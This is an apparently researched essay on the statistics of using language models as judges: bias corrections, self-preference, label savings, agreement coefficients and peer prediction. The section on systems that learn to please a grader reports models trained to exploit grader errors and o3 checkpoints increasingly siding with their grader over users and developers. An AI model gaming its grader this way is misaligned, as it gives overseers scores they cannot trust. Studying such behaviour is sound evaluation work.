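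Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the chance that the judge approves an answer depends only on whether the answer is right. They acknowledge that this can fail if the judge also responds to length or style, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.8 on short answers and 0.4 on long ones. If three quarters of the first system's wrong answers are short and three quarters of the second's are long, the judge's overall specificity is 0.7 for the first system and 0.5 for the second, as in the table. Separate corrections would remove the false gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also offers a version of its estimator that groups the answers. Both methods work only if the evaluator knows which feature of the answers affects the judge.

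### A correction that made a wrong ranking worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can fail badly. The study compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

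Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new challenger with no labels of its own. The gaps are in percentage points, and the estimates are medians over resampled data, so they don't always subtract exactly:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
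| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Shared correction | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Separate corrections | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

Gemma was the better model, but the pass rates put it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The 95% interval for the shared correction ran from −49 to −19 points, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that Gemma was worse. Separate corrections avoided this, but their interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was better.

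The judge approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both models, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma. The ranking failed mainly because the judge rejected so many of Gemma's correct answers, not because either model's wrong answers were unusually persuasive. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since the judge graded the reasoning, while the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right.

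Using a judge from Gemma's own family didn't help. Gemma 4 31B also approved 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 97.5% of Qwen's, and its pass rates put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 11.5 points.

### Two diagnostics and what they miss

Fiedler recommends checking two numbers before relying on a corrected score. The first is J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the two systems. If ΔJ is far from zero, the systems should not share a correction.

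Both checks gave clear warnings in biology. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The interval for Gemma ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance on Gemma's answers. ΔJ was −0.29, and its interval excluded zero.

The mathematics results were less clear. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ just included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Fiedler therefore treats the checks as warnings rather than proof that a correction is safe.

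ΔJ can also be zero when the judge's error rates differ greatly between systems. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one system, and a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 on another. J is 0.6 for both. If both systems are 50% accurate, their pass rates are 60% and 40%. Correcting both pass rates with the first system's error rates gives estimated accuracies of 50% and 17%.

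Something similar happened with the engineering questions. Mistral Large had higher sensitivity on Gemma than on Qwen (0.71 against 0.65) but lower specificity (0.64 against 0.80). These differences partly cancelled in ΔJ, whose interval included zero. The true gap was 1.2 points in Gemma's favour, but the gap in pass rates was 9.3 points and the shared correction gave 20.8. Checking sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem, because the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero.

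An accurate gap in pass rates doesn't show that the judge is reliable either. On the law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by similar amounts, so the measured gap was 2.5 points against a true 2.6, even though J was below 0.2 for both models.

All these checks require labelled answers from both systems, so a shared correction saves much less labelling, at least until an evaluator has established that the judge's error rates are stable.

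### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Researchers have often suspected that model judges prefer their own writing. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading language models recognised and favoured their own outputs. Models that recognised their outputs better also favoured them more, and fine-tuning could strengthen both tendencies.

A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these explanations by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. To measure bias, the researchers counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

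When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH-500, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model rarely got these questions wrong. The 86% is still troubling for an evaluator because these are the cases where the judge most needs to reject its own answer. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

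Even that 86% doesn't prove that the model favoured its answers because they were its own. It may also be bad at judging questions that it answered wrongly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the replacement just as strongly, self-preference can't be the explanation.

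Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, the control reversed the result, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo giving other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more probability than their own. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another model's judgement.

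Some self-preference remained after the control, especially in larger models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. This comparison covers only 50 questions, but several other large models showed a similar difference on MMLU.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the errors. Excluding the judge's own answers from an evaluation would remove self-preference, but it would not help with errors the judge makes on every system's answers to questions it can't solve.

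### Judges that share the system's mistakes

A judge may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Suppose two systems each get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge approves any answer that matches its own. If the first system repeats the judge's mistakes on 15 questions and the second on 25, the judge's specificity is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second system gets a higher score because its errors are more like the judge's.

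Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this effect with nine judges and 39 models. The models answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in free text, and the judges marked the answers without a key. To measure similarity, the researchers gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form. They then calculated how much more often a judge and a model agreed than two independent models with the same accuracies would:

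similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51%. The judge therefore overrated both models and ranked them in the wrong order. Part of the overrating may come from the difference in format, since the judge marked free-text answers and the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions.

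Better models tend to be more similar to a good judge, which could explain a link between similarity and scores. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, all statistically significant, with lower values for the larger judges. The study is observational, so the judge might be rewarding a style that similar models share.

A judge from a different company than the system it grades may still make related errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one leaderboard dataset, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. A judge that approved whatever matched its own answer would pass all of those shared mistakes.

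The reverse problem occurs when a system is better than the judge, because the system loses credit for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key. A system that gets those 80 and 5 others right scores 95%, because it also matches the key on the 15 questions that both it and the judge get wrong. A system that gets the same 80 and 15 others right scores only 85%.

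Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal is complete for yes/no questions if every system correctly answers every question the judge does. They also produced it on MMLU by using GPT-4's answers as the key to grade versions of Claude Sonnet that they had artificially improved. When Llama 3 70B judged ten actual leading models, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions, so a fairly accurate judge can still rank better models poorly.

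Judges usually do better on questions they can answer. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model's accuracy on a task correlated with its accuracy as a judge of that task at 0.71 to 0.90. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 human-labelled model responses and included a new set of finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the paper found that judges performed poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them good human-written answers greatly improved their agreement with people and reduced self-preference. Evaluators should use such answers when they can get them, but the evaluation is then no longer reference-free.

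### Systems that learn to please a grader

Training can also make a judge err more often on one system than another. Developers often reward a model when a grader approves its output. If the grader sometimes approves wrong answers, training may reward whatever makes those answers look right. A judge with the same weaknesses would then have lower specificity on this system than on one trained differently.

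In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether training makes models side with their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

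This experiment didn't measure any judge's sensitivity or specificity, so it can't show how far a score would move. It does give a reason to doubt that a judge's error rates, measured on one version of a model, will still apply after the model is trained further. A developer who compares two versions with the same judge and an old calibration set assumes that they do.

### Collecting labels for each system

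An evaluator can avoid assuming equal error rates by labelling some of each system's answers. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's bias on the labelled answers and removes it from the pass rate on the rest:

accuracy = pass rate on unlabelled answers + (accuracy − pass rate) on labelled answers

The judge passes 70% of the answers from the system with persuasive errors. If 50% of the system's labelled answers are correct and the judge passes 70% of all its labelled answers, the estimate of the system's accuracy is 70% + (50% − 70%), or 50%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity to calculate this.

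PPI assumes instead that the labelled answers are typical of the rest. Suppose an evaluator labels only hard questions, on which the first system is 25% accurate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the judge passes 45% of these answers, compared with 60% of all answers. PPI then estimates the overall accuracy at 60% + (25% − 45%), or 40%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still returns the true 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Evaluators can satisfy PPI's assumption by choosing which answers to label at random, so it is easier to guarantee than equal error rates across systems.

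A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

accuracy = labelled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

The estimator is ordinary PPI when λ is 1 and uses only the human labels when λ is 0. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the estimate's variance. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of magnifying the judge's errors.

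On the biology questions, Fiedler gave PPI++ the same total number of labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7) when the true gap was 4.8. Doubling the labels gave 14.2 points. The labelled questions probably happened to suit Gemma better than the other questions did. By Fiedler's approximate formula, λ was only about 0.08 for Gemma, so the judge had almost no influence on Gemma's estimate. In mathematics, law and engineering, the PPI++ interval contained the true gap with either judge.

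Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction if an evaluator reuses another system's labels, assumes the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, and chooses λ to remove the bias. The estimate therefore still depends on 1/J, with the same risk of magnifying a false gap.

### How many labels a judge can save

If every system needs its own labels, the judge is useful only if it reduces the number required. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this saving. For a random sample of labelled answers, the best unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by at most

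1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The limit holds however many unlabelled answers the judge marks.

In the example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels can be worth at most 320. For the system with persuasive errors, ρ² is 0.19, so the limit is 247. For Gemma on the biology questions, Mistral Large's measured error rates imply a gain of less than 1%.

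Dorner and colleagues also prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones, and adding its verdicts to the labels gives an estimate as precise as 1.8 times as many labels would give alone. If the judge approves every answer instead, it is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information.

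The second case shows why a high rate of agreement with human labels can be misleading. A judge that agrees with the labels 95% of the time could overrate or underrate a system by up to 5 points. If it overrates one system and underrates another, its scores are guaranteed to rank the two correctly only when their true accuracies differ by more than 10 points.

The savings that Dorner and colleagues observed were often well below the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped, but the savings were still below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Judges newer than these 2024 models are more accurate, but so are the systems that evaluators most want to measure, and the proof depends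 only on whether the judge or the system is more accurate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can be less precise than simply averaging the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach at least 85% on both to improve on human labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test of responses to instructions, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

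The saving can be larger when the judge marks answers more accurately than the system produces them. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, Dorner and colleagues' limit rises from two to four. This could happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when developers have enough labelled data to train a specialised judge.

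## A judge's repeatability and the assumption of one right rating

Measuring a judge's error rates on every system takes many labels, so evaluators often offer simpler evidence that a judge can be trusted. They report how often it repeats its own verdicts, how often it agrees with people, or how well its scores on different criteria fit together. Each statistic takes something for granted about the judge's errors or about the outputs in the test:

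| Statistic | What it compares | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run agreement | The judge's verdicts on the same output | Errors change from run to run |
| Raw agreement | The judge's verdicts and human labels | The labels are right, and lucky matches are rare |
| Cohen's kappa | The same, after allowing for lucky matches | The labels are right, and the sample has a typical mix of good and bad outputs |
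| Internal consistency | The judge's scores on different criteria or questions | Errors are unrelated, and the outputs vary in quality as much as usual |

### Repeating a verdict

A judge that always picks the first of two responses is perfectly repeatable, but it is right only half the time if the evaluator shuffles the responses. Agreement between repeated runs measures only self-agreement, which is whether the judge gives the same verdict each time, so it misses errors the judge makes on every run.

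Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of responses from three benchmarks: MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct choice. For most of the judges, the researchers repeated each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times at temperature 0, and also swapped the order of the responses. The table gives repeatability on MT-Bench, where 1 means that the verdicts never varied:

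| Judge | Repeatability | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, but swapping the responses changed more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts. Each pair has one correct choice, so when the two verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. That means at least 18% of its verdicts were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very repeatable and was one of the two best judges on all three benchmarks, so high repeatability isn't a bad sign either.

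Norman and colleagues also measured position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. They calculated how far the win rate of the response shown first, over both orders, was from 50%. For Qwen, the difference was 19.2 percentage points. Without ties, it can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change after swapping, or about 9 points for Qwen, so ties may have affected it. The table's figures for changed verdicts are easier to interpret.

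Repeatability also depends on the temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average at a temperature of 1. Taking the majority verdict over several runs reduces this noise but not position bias. For 28% of the questions, it took at least 15 runs to get close to a stable result.

Repeated runs of one prompt also cannot show how much the verdicts depend on its wording. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten reasoning models as judges of whether answers were accurate. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, but the judges' accuracy rarely changed much. A stricter judge can be no more accurate if it accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025)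 observes that researchers have tested judges' repeatability extensively but have paid much less attention to whether judges measure what they are supposed to.

### Agreement with people

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a median agreement of 83% between judges and human experts across 13 studies. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each say "good" at random 90% of the time. They would both say "good" on 81% of items and both say "bad" on 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

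Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. For the random raters it is 82%, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9% and kappa was 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the explanation, seems to account for only about half of the gap. If people and the judge each choose the first response, the second response and a tie equally often, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.511 would correspond to agreement on about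 67% of all comparisons. Ties probably account for the other half of the gap, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

The gap between the agreement rate and kappa also shrinks as judges improve. With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so the gap equals the disagreement rate. On RewardBench, where judges did best, the average gap was about 10 points.

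A judge's ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so small differences changed the order. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also test different skills, and a judge may be good at predicting people's preferences (MT-Bench) but bad at recognising correct answers (JudgeBench).

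### When almost every output is good

Kappa can also make a good judge look bad. Suppose a judge labels 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad outputs correctly. Its kappa depends on how many of the tested outputs are good:

| Good outputs in the sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.43 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.14 |

In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluated summaries of legal reasoning, two sets of ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings were the same. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found kappas near or below zero for several judges of coding agents and attributed most of them to violations being rare in the sample.

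Some researchers therefore choose other coefficients. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% for two labels. These don't drop sharply when one label dominates, but they can be high even when raters agree only by chance. For the two raters who say "good" at random 90% of the time, PABAK is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.78.

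A sample with very few bad outputs contains little evidence about whether the judge can recognise them, and no coefficient can fix that. It is more informative to add bad outputs to the sample and report the judge's accuracy on good and bad outputs separately.

### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Internal-consistency coefficients seem attractive because they require no human labels. Educational researchers developed them to test whether the questions in an exam measure the same thing. For a judge that marks answers against a yes/no checklist, a common choice is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20:

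KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²]

K is the number of checklist items, pⱼ is the share of answers that the judge credits with item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

Suppose a perfect judge marks answers against a ten-item checklist. If half the answers satisfy every item and half satisfy none, KR-20 is 1. If each answer instead has an independent 50% chance of satisfying each item, KR-20 is about zero, although the judge is still perfect. A judge that ignores the checklist and gives full marks to long answers and none to short ones also gets a KR-20 of 1.

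*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhu built short answers to science questions by choosing which of ten checklist items each would contain, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

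The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's measured rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised it again. Repeating the same kind of mistake within an answer can therefore make a judge appear more reliable.

Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that evaluators might mistake for the accuracy of pass/fail decisions. Depending on the pass mark, a judge that never made a mistake would score only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. The real judge's pass/fail decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time.

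The correct labels showed errors that the coefficients couldn't detect. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked, but rejected only 0.1% of the items they contained. For example, it marked an explanation of how a refrigerator works as describing an expansion valve, which the explanation never mentioned. Zhu recommends reporting these error rates and calculating any reliability coefficient on the correct labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. Without labels, an evaluator can still reword the judge's instructions to measure how much its verdicts depend on the wording. The study tested only one judge. The answers it used repeat the checklist items word for word, so a more realistic task would probably produce more errors.

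The choice of systems matters in the same way as the choice of answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that when the comparison was limited to ten current frontier models, differences between them accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of questions. It estimated that two systems' scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, had to differ by more than 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the questions, to be distinguishable from noise. The median improvement in the published results it examined was 0.28 points.

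### Verdicts that the rubric does not explain

A judge can have high internal consistency without following its instructions. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the verdicts the scores on these five criteria could explain, allowing for unequal weights and interactions between criteria.

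The formula left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained with reasoning on and up to 90% with reasoning off. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a more general form of KR-20, was about 0.90 or higher across the judges for correctness, completeness and style. Most pairs of criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between the criteria.

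Unexplained variation isn't necessarily error. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject of the query, and one formula can't fully describe weights that change from query to query. The researchers also recorded a verdict of no preference when they couldn't extract an answer, which may have added noise. Some correlation between criteria is natural, because better models tend to write responses that are both more correct and more complete. But these explanations seem unlikely to account for 90% of the variation.

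The final rankings showed none of this. After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses, the five criteria explained almost all the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. Some of the stability may be real, because combining hundreds of verdicts reduces random noise.

### When people disagree about the right rating

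Measuring agreement with human labels, like correcting scores by sensitivity and specificity, assumes that each output has one right rating. Evaluators usually get that rating by combining several people's ratings, which can make a judge look better than a person even if the judge has no extra insight.

Suppose 60% of people would call a response helpful and 40% would not. A judge that always says "helpful" matches the majority of five randomly chosen raters 68% of the time, while another randomly chosen person matches it only 54% of the time. The judge looks more accurate because it always chooses the more popular side. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when raters disagree, combining their labels often makes judges appear to match or surpass people. The choice of raters also matters, since *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large differences between groups of annotators on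 individual items, which small leaderboards hid.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies the further problem that one person may consider several ratings reasonable. For instance, whether a comment is toxic can depend on missing context or an unclear definition. Most rating tasks make people choose one answer anyway, and a judge may resolve the same uncertainty differently from how people do.

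In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 70 are clear cases and 30 could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic. When people must choose one label, they call the 30 "not toxic". Judge A rates only "not toxic" as reasonable for those 30 and gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B gets every clear case right and rates both labels as reasonable for the 30, but calls them "toxic" when it must choose.

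| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people's single ratings | 90% | 70% |
| Agrees with people on whether "toxic" is a reasonable rating | 60% | 100% |

Standard validation would select Judge A, but a moderator who wants to remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic would do much better with Judge B.

Single ratings don't contain enough information to detect this mistake. If 20% of raters choose "toxic", the share who would accept that rating could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single ratings identify what raters consider reasonable only if the task tells raters how to answer when several ratings seem right.

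In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than the judges their own method selected. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the study, which had eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on single ratings and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

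These figures depend on assumptions about the human raters. The datasets contained only people's single ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other ratings each person would have accepted. They varied the chance that someone who chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one, using the range they had measured for the judges. For the fluency of summaries, this chance ran from 10% to 53% depending on the judge. They also assumed that the chance was the same for every item in a task, which may not be true of real raters. The 31% is therefore the largest loss under plausible assumptions, and it has not been observed with actual raters.

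The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people and judges to select every reasonable rating. The evaluator then calculates how often people and the judge include each rating, and takes the average squared difference between the two sets of shares. This may take raters more effort, but it needs no more computing.

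Evaluators who already have single ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use that sample to estimate how people choose when several ratings seem reasonable. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. If only single ratings are available, comparing the full distributions of people's and the judge's answers usually works better than comparing majority labels.

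Someone must still decide how to treat the ambiguous outputs. One moderator might remove a comment if 20% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable rating, while another might require a majority. Collecting every reasonable rating lets each moderator apply their own threshold to the same data.

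## Scoring answers by the information they carry about other answers

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Peer prediction uses a similar subtraction to pay people for reports that nobody can check, such as grades for essays. It rewards a report for the information it gives about other people's reports. If honest reports all depend on the quality of the same item, each one helps predict the others, so the method can reward honesty even when nobody knows the item's true quality.

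### Rewarding a report for predicting another

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Their method turns each person's report into a forecast of someone else's report and scores that forecast. Suppose half of all essays are good, and two graders are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of essays, so the method treats "good" as a 68% forecast that the other grader will say "good", and "bad" as a 32% forecast. If the other grader is honest, reporting honestly gets a better average Brier score (0.22) than always reporting the opposite (0.35), since lower scores are better.

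This method has two weaknesses. Whoever runs it must already know how the graders' reports are related, because the 68% is calculated from that relationship. Also, if both graders call every essay good, each gets a Brier score of 0.10, which is better than the score they get by reporting honestly.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule for yes/no reports that avoids both:

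score = agreement on the same item − expected agreement on different items

They estimate the second term from other items that the two graders marked separately. Graders who call every essay good always agree, whether they marked the same essay or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. The two honest graders agree on 68% of essays, and their marks on different essays would match 50% of the time, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, compared with 0.50 for two perfect graders.

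Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that each grader does best by making an effort and reporting honestly if all the others do, and that no other equilibrium pays more, though graders who all reversed their verdicts would earn just as much. The proofs assume that graders' reports are related only through the quality of the item, and that a grader who makes no effort can only guess.

### Two graders who report only length

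Real graders can also see features that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose half the essays are longer than average, and length is unrelated to quality. Two graders who say "good" whenever an essay is long always agree on the same essay, but only half the time on different ones:

| Graders | Agreement, same essay | Agreement, different essays | Score | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
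| Both call everything good | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Both honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | 80% |
| Both report length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| One honest, one reports length | 50% | 50% | 0 | 80% and 50% |

Graders who all report length score almost three times as high as honest graders, and as high as perfect graders would. Reporting length is also stable, because an honest grader whose colleagues all report length scores 0 and would gain by joining them.

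Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that no scoring rule can fully solve this problem if it uses only the graders' reports, without advance knowledge of how their observations are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which all the graders would be better off reporting a signal that takes little effort to observe. If that signal and a careful judgement produce the same pattern of reports, the rule has to give both the same score, and the signal takes less effort. In some experiments with people, participants reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative reports.

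### Spot checks against the truth

Gao and colleagues compared peer prediction with a simpler scheme, in which a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, checks a random sample of the essays. The other graders earn a reward for agreeing with the trusted grader on those essays and a fixed amount on the rest.

Suppose the trusted grader is always right, and reading an essay takes a grader effort worth 0.03 points. Using the same subtraction as before, an honest grader earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on a checked essay, and a grader who reports length earns 0. Reading is worthwhile if the chance of a check is at least 10%, whatever the other graders do.

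Suppose the unchecked essays use peer prediction instead of a fixed payment. If everyone reports length, each earns 0.50 per unchecked essay. Everyone being honest pays better than this only when checks cover at least 56% of essays. Shrinking the peer-prediction reward brings this figure closer to 10%, but never below it. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction rules they surveyed never reduces the number of checks needed for the corresponding guarantee.

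Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as wasteful, but their model contains no low-effort signal for graders to coordinate on. The argument for spot checks also holds only if careful grading matches the trusted grades better than the low-effort signal does.

These results are about incentives. A language model not trained on the score has no incentive to coordinate with other models, but its answers may still share signals with theirs that take little effort to produce, such as topic or writing style.

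### Peer reviews with no gold standard

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, applied the idea to reviews of research papers. Their metric, GEM, uses a language model to measure how much a candidate review helps to predict another review of the same paper:

score = log P(other review | candidate review) − log P(other review)

A candidate review that makes the other review ten times more probable scores 2.3, the natural log of 10. The average of this score estimates the mutual information between the reviews, or how much one reveals about the other. The other review doesn't have to be especially good.

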